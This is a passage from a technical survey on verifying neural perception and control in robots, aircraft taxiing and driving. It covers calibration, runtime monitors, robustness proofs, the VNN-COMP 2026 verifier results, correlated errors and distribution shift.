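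The independence assumption could explain the shortfalls in the table, since one bad lamp can make several answers wrong at once. Azran and Keren simulated such shared errors, starting from GPT-4.1's probabilities. The sets grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size, but their stated probability stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the true one. Most of the shortfalls in the table are larger than that, which suggests that the probabilities for individual facts are also wrong. However, the simulation covered only one shared cause at a time, and real errors may depend on each other in more complicated ways.

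To plan, the system looks for the largest set from which a single plan still works. With GPT-4.1, this raised the success rate from 70.7 to 80.0 percent on groceries, where a planner that knew the true state reached 95 percent, and from 16.7 to 32.6 percent on blocks. The blocks figures are hard to reconcile with the table. GPT-4.1's best guess was right 79 percent of the time, and planning from the true state always succeeded, so planning from the best guess should have worked in most cases. The two experiments may define the state or success differently. The groceries result has no such conflict, so it is safer to rely on.

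GPT-4.1 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so these studies are more useful for comparing ways of using a model's answers than for judging the visual accuracy of current models.

### When the network outputs the action

Vision-language-action models also do without the list of facts. They take camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and output motor commands. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) describes a common type that generates one token for each dimension of the movement, such as how far to turn the wrist or whether to close the gripper, and gives each possible token a probability. Other designs generate smooth movements by a different process that provides no token probabilities.

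An end-to-end policy has no obvious counterpart to the observation model O(o | s). With a separate controller, an engineer can combine the measured O(o | s) with the controller's known response to each label to get P(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. With an end-to-end policy, the engineer has to measure P(a | s) directly. Those measurements would be enough to build a Markov chain if the policy chose among a few actions from the current image alone. But seven action dimensions with 256 values each give about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible actions, and their probabilities also depend on the instruction and often on earlier images. Unlike a table of label errors, the measurements would also become invalid whenever the engineer changed how the robot chooses its actions.

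Local robustness also loses its usual meaning here, as it did for TaxiNet. A verifier could instead bound how much a small change in the pixels can alter the motor command. That bound would be hard to compute for a network of this size, and it wouldn't show that the command was good.

To estimate the probability that the robot will complete its task, Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens and test how well calibrated the result is. They treat this average as a proxy, because the model learned to predict the next action rather than task success. If a cup can be grasped equally well from the left or the right, a good policy might give each option a probability of 0.5 and succeed either way. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a robot can also keep issuing confident actions after it has missed its grasp.

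Two lightweight corrections improved calibration. The first rephrases the instruction in several ways and averages the resulting confidences, while the robot still carries out the action predicted from the original wording. Zollo and Zemel report that this consistently reduced calibration error across models and tasks. The second recalibrates each dimension of the movement separately, because a policy can be overconfident about the wrist and underconfident about the gripper.

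*VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance of success from everything the robot has observed so far, without changing the policy. It scores each step by comparing it with successful demonstrations, combines the scores and calibrates the result on past outcomes. *CalVLA* retrains the policy so that its token probabilities are higher in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same task. The resulting ranking of attempts could be used to trigger a call for help, but an operator couldn't tell from it alone whether the risk of failure is 1 percent or 20 percent.

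Even a calibrated success probability can't replace an observation model. It doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, such as a robot dropping a sponge and a robot hitting a person. It also applies to a whole attempt under one policy, so a model checker can't use it to work out what would happen under a different policy.

Zollo and Zemel tested four models only in simulation, and caution that applying their findings to real robots would take much more work. Results like these don't show how many robots or cars run on such policies outside the laboratory.

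### Limiting what the policy may do

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for machines that contain foundation models, which are large pre-trained networks such as vision-language models. They consider it far from technically feasible to prove such a network correct as a whole, so they propose verifying the parts around it.

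For operation, they rely on an older design called Simplex. A capable learned controller normally drives the machine, and a simple verified controller takes over when a monitor detects that safety is no longer assured. The learned controller doesn't need to be proven safe, because it keeps control only while the monitor's conditions hold. Shielding is milder because it blocks or alters only single actions.

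Suppose an end-to-end policy drives the warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second. The robot brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs up to 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.2 metres between checks. A monitor that brakes whenever something stationary is within 1.2 metres, plus a margin for measurement error, prevents every collision with such an obstacle, whatever the policy outputs.

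That argument needs a monitor that can detect the obstacle. If the monitor uses a laser scanner, the engineer needs the scanner's error rates. If it uses a camera and a classifier, the engineer still has to estimate O(o | s), though for a much simpler task than the policy's. The two systems may also fail together. If the policy heads for an obstacle on 1 percent of trips and the monitor misses 10 percent of obstacles, a crash happens on 0.1 percent of trips only if the failures are independent. Glare that blinds two cameras at once could bring the figure close to 1 percent.

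The monitor's thresholds are often empirical as well. Zheng and colleagues expect engineers to find many of them by testing and state that they are not formal guarantees. One example is how much uncertainty to accept before switching to the fallback. The fallback must also be safe in the situation at hand. Braking works for a robot in an aisle, while a drone needs something like a verified hover.

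### The case for keeping a symbolic interface

Zheng and colleagues oppose letting a foundation model control the machine directly. They want it to produce an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and relations, that other software uses for planning. Their main reason is that safety requirements are stated in terms of objects and relations. Testing or proving that a system meets the requirement "keep away from pedestrians", for example, requires some part of the system to represent pedestrians explicitly. An explicit description also lets engineers trace an accident to perception or to planning, and replace one part without repeating all the work on the other.

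The usual objection to a fixed vocabulary is that it leaves something out. A robot whose perception can report only "obstacle" or "clear" can't tell its planner that the floor is wet, whereas an end-to-end policy might learn to slow down on a shiny floor without anyone having defined a category for it. Zheng and colleagues concede that if the description omits a pedestrian or presents an uncertain relation as definite, the planner can reason correctly from a wrong description of the scene. They therefore want the interface to convey uncertainty, the origin of each statement and the conditions under which it holds, and to report "unknown" when those conditions fail.

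RoVLaP and the perception-based planner already do part of this, since they pass on probabilities rather than the labels older systems used. In both studies, this worked better than letting a network choose the actions, although neither study tested a modern vision-language-action model. The probabilities cover only facts that someone listed in advance, so the wet floor is still a problem.

Without an interface, an engineer can still test the machine as a whole. About 3,000 independent runs without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs under the tested conditions. The engineer would have to repeat these runs each time the policy is retrained.

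## Does passing a robustness check mean the label is right?

DeepDECS uses the result of robustness verification as evidence about whether a label is correct, while an ordinary confusion matrix doesn't include that result. How useful the result is depends on how often robust labels are correct. This has to be measured, because a robust label can be wrong and a correct label may not be robust.

### Robust and wrong

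A classifier that always outputs "clear" passes the robustness check on every picture, because no change to a picture alters the output. This includes pictures of a blocked aisle, for which "clear" is the wrong label.

Passing a robustness check does not show that the label is right. Suppose a network receives a distance and should output "near" below 3 metres, and the check passes if the label stays the same for every distance within ε = 0.1 metres of the input. A network that switches labels at exactly 3 metres is never wrong, but it fails the check at 2.95 metres because 3.02 metres gets the other label. A faulty network that switches at 3.2 metres passes the check at 3.05 metres, where its "near" is wrong.

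A robustness proof supports the label of a new input if the network correctly labels an input within ε of it that has the same true class. The verifier has proved that the network gives every input within ε the same label, so the new input's label is also right. The faulty network doesn't meet this condition at 3.05 metres, because the distances within ε that it labels correctly, such as 2.98 metres, belong to the other class.

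This argument requires a stored picture with a known class within ε of the robot's new one, and a reason to believe the true class can't change over such a small distance. The second requirement is often reasonable, since changing every pixel slightly doesn't remove an obstacle. The first is much harder to meet. Even a small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value matched a stored picture to within ε with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole picture would match with a probability of about 4 in 100 trillion. Real pixels vary together, but that can also prevent a match, because a slightly brighter lamp could shift nearly all of them by more than ε.

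### What certified accuracy leaves out

Engineers therefore have to measure how often robust labels are right. Papers usually report certified accuracy instead, which is the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and proved robust. For example, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) counts a prediction for a rotated digit only if it is within 10 degrees of the true value and the proof covers the required radius. Counting only correct predictions keeps a constant classifier from scoring well, but planning also requires the share of inputs whose predictions are robust and wrong.

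*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes a network that labels 83.54 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. For 66.04 percent of the photographs, the label is correct and a verifier proved it robust to changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value. The network labels the other 16.46 percent wrongly. Wrong labels can also be robust, and the figures don't show how many of these are. If all of them were, only 80 percent of the labels that pass the robustness check would be correct, which is lower than the network's overall accuracy. If a tenth of them were, almost 98 percent would be correct.

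Some competition tests put the true class into the property, so the verifier has to prove that every input in the ball gets the correct label. A robot can't run that test on a new picture because it doesn't have the true class.

### Does robustness add anything to confidence?

In the DeepDECS robot study, the robustness check was only a second threshold on the gap between two scores, so it can't be used to answer this question. *Robustness quantification* (2025) makes a more direct comparison for generative classifiers, which model how likely each combination of features is in each class. It defines robustness differently, as how far the model's own probabilities could be wrong before the predicted class changes for a fixed input.

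Suppose such a model gives one combination of features a joint probability of 0.30 with "blocked" and 0.10 with "clear", and gives a rarer combination 0.03 and 0.01. Its confidence in "blocked" is 75 percent in both cases. But if each probability could be wrong by 0.015, only the prediction for the rare combination could change. Robustness in this sense can therefore show that an input is unusual when the confidence doesn't.

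The study found that robustness identified reliable predictions about as well as measures of uncertainty did when there was plenty of training data and no distribution shift. Robustness did better when there was little data or a shift. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) and *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) suggest that combining robustness with measures of uncertainty could work even better.

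These results make it plausible that a robustness verdict adds information to a confidence score. But they come from artificial data and simple classifiers, and *Robustness quantification* lists deep networks and real data as future work. They are also not evidence about proofs about pixel changes, because a network can be very stable around a picture unlike anything in its training data.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

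The annual competition tests every verifier on the same networks and properties, with the same time limits and equally priced hardware. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 percent. Nearly a third of the track's instances involve text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN decided 91 percent of the rest. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

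The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the tests closest to perception and control.

| Test | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
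| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The ACAS Xu networks are a good measure of progress in verification. When researchers first verified them, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its tests let only a single pixel change. The transformers are tiny; *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes them as having two or three layers and about 60 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their test allows changes of just 1/255, and α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 instances in 2025 and 123 in 2026. The test excludes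 instances that a simple method can prove and those with known counterexamples, so the share proved isn't typical of all images. Even so, these networks are thousands of times smaller than the vision-language models that some robots now use.

Support for object detectors is similarly limited. The competition's detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone and takes 52 × 52 pixel images. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 instances, up from 61 the year before. The property holds if at least one bounding box still marks the same object with enough confidence, so proving it rules out a missed object but not a false alarm elsewhere in the image.

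No tool proved any of the instances for traffic signs, which are the most relevant to driving. Nearly all the weights in these networks are either 1 or −1, so the networks are small and need little computation to run.

### Proofs that are wrong

Competing verifiers sometimes disagree about an instance, and a valid counterexample then shows that the claimed proof is false. In 2025, Vanderbilt University's tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 instances that used photographs from 100 classes. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 instances received both answers.

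Rounding makes such conflicts hard to judge. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the same counterexample can violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the robust radius that exact arithmetic would give from the one that a program computes. In scoring the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues recorded 62 wrong results when they required counterexamples to violate the property exactly, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

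The 2025 competition also included 50 instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof was probably due to a fault in the verifier. The verifiers CORA and NeuralSAT claimed 30 proofs between them. Strict scoring accepted all 30, but scoring with a tolerance rejected them.

For 2026 the organisers decided that only an exact counterexample can refute another tool's proof. Under this rule, α,β-CROWN had one wrong result, Vibecheck none, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. These counts include answers with missing counterexamples. Some errors may have gone unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. Since that test excludes instances with known counterexamples, a false proof there is unlikely to lose points.

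Wrong proofs do little harm in DeepDECS because its measured error rates already include their effect, provided the robot runs the same verifier that was used to measure those rates. A planner that treats a proof as certain doesn't account for wrong proofs.

### When the verifier runs out of time

A verifier with a time limit may show that a network is robust, show that it isn't, or fail to decide. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks that had been trained by their developers to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, long enough for a robot moving at 2 metres per second to travel 2 kilometres, α,β-CROWN still left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided.

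Allowing a third answer is an established idea. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and finds the most common label. If there is high confidence that this label's probability is above one half, the method returns the label and a radius within which the label can't change. Otherwise it abstains. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the size of the noise, p is a lower bound on the label's probability, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A p of 0.99 gives a radius of 2.33σ. Proving a radius of 4σ with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 100,000 copies, so this method also takes time.

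An observation model should treat "undecided" as a separate observation. The engineer counts errors as in DeepDECS, but runs the verifier under the robot's time limit. With one check, a table for K classes has 3K columns instead of 2K. If some columns contain too few pictures, the engineer can merge "undecided" with "counterexample", but should do this before choosing the controller.

Merging undecided cases with failures can hide a real difference between networks. The CIFAR-10 network with 66.04 percent certified accuracy has a wider version with only 60.28 percent, but the verifier also left more cases undecided for the wider network, 14.33 percent compared with 6.58 percent. If every undecided case were correct and robust, the wider network would be ahead, at 74.6 percent to 72.6 percent.

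The verdict also depends on the computer, because the verifier has a time limit. On a slower or busier machine, some pictures move from "proved" to "undecided", which changes the error rates in both groups even though the network and the warehouse are the same. Engineers should therefore measure the table's entries on the robot's own hardware, or limit the verifier's number of steps instead of its time. The model should also include the wait for a verdict, because an obstacle can arrive during it.

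### Fog, glare and a new viewpoint

Most robustness proofs cover tiny, separate changes to each pixel. Fog changes all the pixels together and by much more. A simple model of fog replaces each pixel value x by

x' = (1 − t)x + tg

where g is the brightness of the fog and t, between 0 and 1, is its thickness. On a scale from 0 to 1, a dark pixel of 0.1 in thin fog with g = 0.8 and t = 0.1 rises by 0.07, or about 18/255. That is nine times the change allowed in the CIFAR-10 example.

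Fog isn't necessarily harder to verify, because one number describes it. When the two values can change separately, the toy network from the first section is guaranteed to keep its label at the point (0.8, 0.3) only if each change is below 0.125. Fog with g = 0.9 and t = 0.4 turns the point into (0.84, 0.54). The second value moves by 0.24, but the label stays the same, because this network uses only the difference between the values and fog shrinks that difference gradually. The label holds for every t below 0.5. Glare that adds 0.3 to only the second value changes the label.

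A verifier can handle fog by treating the fog thickness t as the network's only input and adding the formula as an extra first layer. DeepCert, a tool that Paterson and colleagues presented in 2021, used this method for haze, blur and contrast changes. The proof then covers a condition that engineers can describe, such as "fog up to thickness 0.3", but the formula ignores the fact that real fog is thicker over distant objects.

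The view from a new position can't be computed from the old picture alone, because objects move across the image and hidden surfaces appear. The competition's MetaRoom test uses a dense 3D scan of a room to work out what a camera would see after a small movement. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays the same in 93 of 100 instances and found counterexamples in 6. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of travel this way would take 50,000 proofs for a single scene. The test also lets every pixel vary separately within its range, so each proof covers many images that no camera position would produce.

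Learned image generators allow larger changes to an image. One competition test uses a generator that slants handwritten digits, and six tools decided all 72 of its instances. Another uses generated pictures of a vehicle at a given distance and checks whether a network's estimate is close to that distance. The property includes the true distance, so a proof shows that the estimate is close to correct as well as stable. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 instances and found counterexamples for 12. These proofs cover only generated pictures, as with the imitation cameras that Katz and colleagues studied.

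### An attacker who chooses the picture

An error rate is an average over the pictures a camera normally takes, so it doesn't limit how often a robot errs when an attacker chooses the picture. The warehouse robot misses 10 percent of obstacles, but an attacker who knows which pictures cause a miss could make it miss every time, which would lower its probability of a safe passage from 0.926 to 0.73. The attacker would need to control only about 5 percent of the robot's looks at a blocked aisle to push that probability below the required 0.9.

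*Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) analyses this kind of threat directly in the Markov chain. The attacker may change chosen transition probabilities by up to ε, which here limits changes to probabilities rather than pixels. As in the problem Kraske and colleagues pose, the engineer chooses the largest acceptable loss, here called δ. The system is robust if no permitted change lowers its probability of success by more than δ.

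The engineer can check a given δ or search for the most damaging attack. Oakley and colleagues also distinguish attackers who can only alter transitions that already have nonzero probability from those who can add new ones. The second kind matters for classifiers because an attacker may be able to cause an error that never occurred in the test data. In computing their tolerance, Kraske and colleagues assume that such errors remain impossible.

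To find the worst attack, one method repeatedly adjusts the probabilities and recomputes the result with PRISM. Another first derives a formula for the probability of success, which is fast when only a few probabilities can change. Both use an optimiser that searches locally, so they could miss the worst attack. For limits of this kind, a model checker for Markov chains with interval probabilities can prove that no permitted attack is worse than δ.

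Robustness proofs can give the analysis a realistic limit on the attacker. Suppose the robot labels 90 percent of blocked-aisle pictures correctly and a verifier proves 80 percent both correct and robust. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most the proved amount can't alter those labels, so the miss rate under attack is at most 20 percent. The probability of a safe passage is then at least 0.876 if the false-alarm rate stays the same. Certified accuracy on clear-aisle pictures gives a similar limit on false alarms. Undecided pictures count as possible errors, so a slow verifier makes the limit looser but still valid.

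Running the check on the robot also guarantees that an attacker who changes a picture by at most ε can't change its label and still have it pass. If the changed picture passes, every picture within ε of it gets the same label, including the original. A robot that drives only when a "clear" label passes the check therefore misses at most the 10 percent of obstacles it would have missed without the attack. The attacker can still keep the robot waiting by making pictures fail. A confidence threshold doesn't give this guarantee unless the engineer also knows how fast the network's scores can change as the picture changes.

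This is the best reason to prefer a proof to a confidence score, but it holds only if the verifier is sound and the attacker's changes stay within ε. Someone who places an object in front of the camera can change many pixels by far more than ε.

### An experiment to measure the value of a proof

An experiment could settle how much a robustness proof helps a planner in ordinary driving without an attacker. It would need a classifier with several classes and a verifier that computes new bounds around each picture, so that the verdict isn't just another confidence threshold. Engineers would record the true state, predicted label, calibrated confidence and verdict for every test picture.

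They would then build three observation models from the same data. The first would split the labels by two confidence thresholds, the second by one confidence threshold and the robustness verdict, and the third by one confidence threshold and a coin toss. Because extra groups alone can help a planner, they would merge or choose groups so that all three models had the same number of groups. They would use half of the pictures to choose the thresholds and controllers, and the other half to compare collision rates at equal journey times.

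The differences may be small, so the test set has to be large. Suppose one controller misses 3.2 percent of obstacles and another misses 2.4 percent. Detecting that difference with 80 percent probability at the usual 5 percent significance level takes about 6,700 pictures of obstacles per controller, with separate pictures for each. Testing both on the same pictures would usually take fewer. The engineers should also repeat the comparison in dimmer light without refitting the tables, because the results for generative classifiers suggest that robustness may be most useful after a distribution shift.

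## Do measured error rates hold in new conditions and from frame to frame?

A planner can use an error rate measured on test images only if two assumptions hold, and either can fail without the other. First, the test images must represent the conditions in which the robot operates, including the light, the weather and the place. Second, in any given state of the model, an error in one frame must not make an error in the next frame more likely. Even a perfectly representative sample of images from a year of taxiing may not show whether the images that cause errors are scattered through the year or all come from one foggy morning.

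Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that measured error rates hold in new conditions. Their Markov chain also assumes that the rates hold from frame to frame, because it draws a new estimate from the same table of error rates at every step.

### Ten retries in the same glare

The taxiing system aborts after its guard rejects ten images in a row. The estimated chance of this, 3 in 100 million, assumes that each image is rejected independently with probability 0.179. But low sun shining into the lens will still be there when the camera takes the next picture. If the cause of the first rejection lasts through all ten attempts, the chance of an abort stays near 18 percent.

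Most real causes lie in between. If r is the probability that a picture fails when the one before it failed, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.179 × r⁹.

| r | Chance of an abort at one step |
|---|---|
| 0.179 (independent) | 0.000003% |
| 0.5 | 0.035% |
| 0.9 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 17.9% |

Even r = 0.5 makes an abort about 10,000 times more likely than the model predicts. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that repeated failures could be a sign of sensor failure or bad weather, both of which tend to last.

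Multiplying per-frame error rates as if errors were independent is more dangerous when it is used to rule out a crash than when it is used to rule out an abort, which only hands the plane to a fail-safe such as the pilot. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracking software loses a stopped vehicle after 9 missed detections in a row, and which crashes after 5 more. With a miss rate of 10 percent and independent misses, the probability that 14 given frames are all misses is 1 in 100 trillion. If each miss is followed by another 80 percent of the time, that probability is about 0.5 percent, although the overall miss rate is still 10 percent.

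### Adding the hidden condition to the model

Suppose glare affects 10 percent of the places where the plane takes pictures. Every picture taken in glare fails the check, and 8.8 percent of the others fail. The overall failure rate is still 17.9 percent. But after one failure the next picture fails with probability 0.60, and after two failures with probability 0.94, because each failure makes it more likely that the plane is in glare.

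The Markov property, that the next state depends only on the current one, fails here because the taxiing model's state doesn't include glare. The model counts failed checks, and an engineer could give each count its own failure probability. However, the counter resets to zero as soon as a picture passes, and the plane may still be in glare at the next step.

A more general fix is to add a condition c, such as "glare" or "no glare", to the state. The model then needs P(c' | c), the probability that condition c' follows condition c, and an observation model O(o | s, c) for each condition. If c includes everything that links one frame's errors to the next frame's, the Markov property holds again.

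Modeling two conditions doubles the number of states and the number of error rates to measure, so each rate is estimated from fewer images. Engineers also need uninterrupted recordings to estimate how long a condition lasts, because a shuffled set of images doesn't contain that information. If the controller can't observe the condition, the planning problem becomes a POMDP, in which the controller maintains a belief about the glare as well as the position.

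The warehouse robot shows how much the condition can matter. In the original model, the robot has an independent 10 percent chance of missing an obstacle each time it looks. Suppose instead that a failing lamp makes it miss every obstacle in 10 percent of aisles and none in the others. The table gives the crash probability for the robot that drives after one "clear" label and for the one that waits for two in a row.

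| Controller | Independent misses | Misses caused by a failing lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Drives after one "clear" | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Drives after two "clear" labels | 2.2% | 2.9% |

With independent misses, a second look prevents most crashes. With the failing lamp, a second look is slightly harmful, because the robot makes the same mistake twice and the extra wait gives a new obstacle time to arrive. The one-look robot is safer with the lamp than with independent misses, because under a good lamp it can look at the same obstacle many times without missing it. Assuming independence can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The assumption is most likely to overstate safety in systems that rely on repeated looks.

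### How errors persist in driving data

Real detectors fall between these extremes. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that detectors often find an object in one frame and miss it in the next even when little has moved, so some misses are brief.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, varied how long misses lasted in a driving simulator. A car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, followed another vehicle to a red light. The researchers replaced the car's perception with a two-state Markov chain that switched between "detected" and "missed", and set the overall detection rate and the average time in each state separately. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75 percent. The length of the misses had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even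 at a low detection rate if the misses were short enough.

Short, frequent errors were not always safer. In another test, a pedestrian stepped into the road, and the tracker kept losing them and treating each new detection as a new object. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame but couldn't estimate their speed. As the probability of losing track approached 0.5, the car no longer braked.

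Those error patterns were invented. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted a similar model to the nuScenes driving data. They ran Apollo's perception software on 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, annotated twice a second, and estimated how the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the software detected it in the previous frame. They did this separately for four levels of visibility and for each 10-metre by 30-degree cell of a grid around the car.

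Each combination has seven parameters, two for detection and five for position errors. One ring of the grid has 12 cells, so it needs 48 combinations and 336 parameters. Some cells contain few objects or none, and the method fills these gaps by assuming that neighbouring cells behave similarly. Adding conditions to an observation model would require roughly this many parameters and a similar way to fill gaps in the data.

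A two-state chain is also limited because the chance that a run of misses ends at the next frame is the same after one missed frame as after twenty. Glare that lasts for minutes would therefore still need its own condition.

### One observation model for each lighting condition

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* builds a separate observation model for each condition, such as bright or dark, by counting errors as in the original taxiing study. An engineer lists the conditions and supplies test images for each. A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, and a route is a sequence of scenarios.

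For each scenario, the method computes a summary with two parts. The vector b gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and the matrix A gives the probabilities of where the system ends up if it doesn't fail. For two scenarios in a row, the failure probabilities are

b = b₁ + A₁b₂

because the system either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. The engineer computes each summary once and can then combine them into any route. For the taxiing system, computing the summaries took 80 seconds. Analysing a single route of 64 bright scenarios directly in PRISM took 482 seconds.

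The table gives the worst-case failure probability over two scenarios of 20 steps each. The starting position holds with at least 90 percent probability.

| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the centre, any heading |
|---|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 | 0.694 |
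| Drawn at random at every step | 0.307 | 0.462 |

The order of the scenarios matters most when the plane may start with a bad heading, presumably because the network corrects the heading better in bright light.

The last row assumes that the light is chosen independently at each step, with bright and dark as likely as they are among the images in Boeing's dataset. The network's heading accuracies on bright, dark and all images (91, 54 and 70 percent) imply that about 57 percent of the images are dark. If 57 percent of trips were entirely dark and the rest entirely bright, the average failure probability would be at most about 0.33, close to the 0.307 in the table. The random-light model therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the average failure probability over many trips, but a poor estimate for any single trip.

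The paper gives a failure bound that holds when the order of the scenarios is unknown. The engineer must find a condition φ on the starting distribution such that, if φ holds, every scenario fails with probability at most ε, and a system that survives meets φ again at the end. The probability of at least one failure in k scenarios, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. In bright light, the paper uses ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6 percent for ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, it uses ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84 percent for five scenarios.

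The paper also applies the method to a simulated racing car, with left turns, right turns and straights as the conditions. The worst-case failure probability is 0.069 for four right turns and 0.338 for four left turns, so a designer might allow the car on a clockwise track but not on an anticlockwise one. Both probabilities are calculated on the assumption that the car always has correct information about which kind of segment it is in.

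Within each scenario, the method still draws every estimate independently. A cloud that darkens a few frames of a bright scenario isn't in the model unless someone has listed it as a condition and collected images of it. The paper leaves continuous changes, such as gradually fading light, to future work.

### What a shift does to intervals and bounds

A confidence interval for an error rate applies to the conditions in which the images were taken. Collecting more images in those conditions narrows the interval but doesn't make it reliable in new ones. The interval for the warehouse robot's miss rate was 6.2 to 15.0 percent with 200 images and 8.2 to 12.0 percent with 1,000. If the miss rate rises to 13 percent in a new warehouse, the interval from 200 images still contains it, but the interval from 1,000 doesn't.

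Conformal bounds have the same weakness. Suppose a bound on the position error holds in 95 percent of runs, and the vehicle then moves to a region where 10 percent of runs take place in fog that always breaks the bound. The bound now holds in only 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, of runs, so the failure rate rises from 5 to 14.5 percent. The engineer could not have predicted this from the calibration data, which contain no fog.

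Dependence between frames also makes intervals too narrow, even without a shift. If n pictures come in groups of m from the same place, and errors within a group have correlation ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent pictures. Two hundred pictures from 20 aisles, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth only about 36. The margin of error should then be 2.3 times as wide. Engineers can avoid this problem by treating a whole run as one data point, as Waite and colleagues do for their conformal bounds, but they then need many more runs.

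Researchers seldom spell out such assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and run-time assurance of machines governed by software. Of the tags given to these assumptions, 8.5 percent concerned sensing or perception and 53.8 percent concerned modelling. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. The survey covers a selection of papers, and some may omit assumptions for lack of space, so it shows what researchers write down more than what engineers check. The paper recommends stating the detection rates and noise limits that a guarantee needs, and showing how the result changes when they get worse.

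### Testing a guarantee in a new environment

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* tests the assumption of no shift. It first computes the lowest probability of safety from an interval MDP, much as Cleaveland and colleagues do. It then collects data in the new environment and estimates how likely the error rates there are to lie within the old ranges. If they do, the old safety guarantee still applies.

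For each state, the method starts by treating every possible set of label probabilities as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update on the new counts. If the warehouse robot misses 20 of 200 obstacles in a new warehouse, the probability that its miss rate there lies within its range of 6.2 to 15.0 percent is about 96 percent. That probability falls to about 46 percent with 30 misses and about 2 percent with 40. This is more informative than a pass or fail result because the engineer can see the guarantee weaken gradually.

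The main experiment simulates an agent that must reach a target in a 12-by-12-unit square using noisy estimates of the target's position. The researchers shifted the environment by adding a constant bias to the estimates and ran 1,000 trials in each version.

| Bias | Observed success rate | Confidence that the old model applies |
|---|---|---|
| None (four datasets) | 100% | 65 to 78% |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
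| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0% |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

The model predicted a success rate between 58 and 100 percent. This was correct when there was no bias, and the method clearly rejected the model in all ten shifted environments. But these were easy cases, because the agent succeeds if it gets within 2 units of the target and even the smallest bias tested was larger than that. The researchers left out smaller biases because they couldn't tell whether those environments were inside the model's range, and those are the cases where an engineer would most need help.

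Another problem is that the method computes a confidence for each state and reports the median, so nearly half of the states could lie well outside their ranges without affecting the result. The paper's theorem covers the most conservative version, which the text describes as taking the lowest confidence of any state. Even the lowest confidence is too high, because the guarantee requires all the states to be within their ranges at once. If each of 576 states is independently within its range with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are is 0.3 percent. A valid guarantee would require far more data per state, or a way to check only the states that matter for safety. The paper suggests concentrating on the states the system is most likely to visit.

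The second experiment uses Mountain Car with noisy images. The reported guarantees of 99.9 percent apply to starting points where the car is already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed. The models also grow quickly, with about 23,000 transitions for this two-dimensional problem.

### What monitoring can restore

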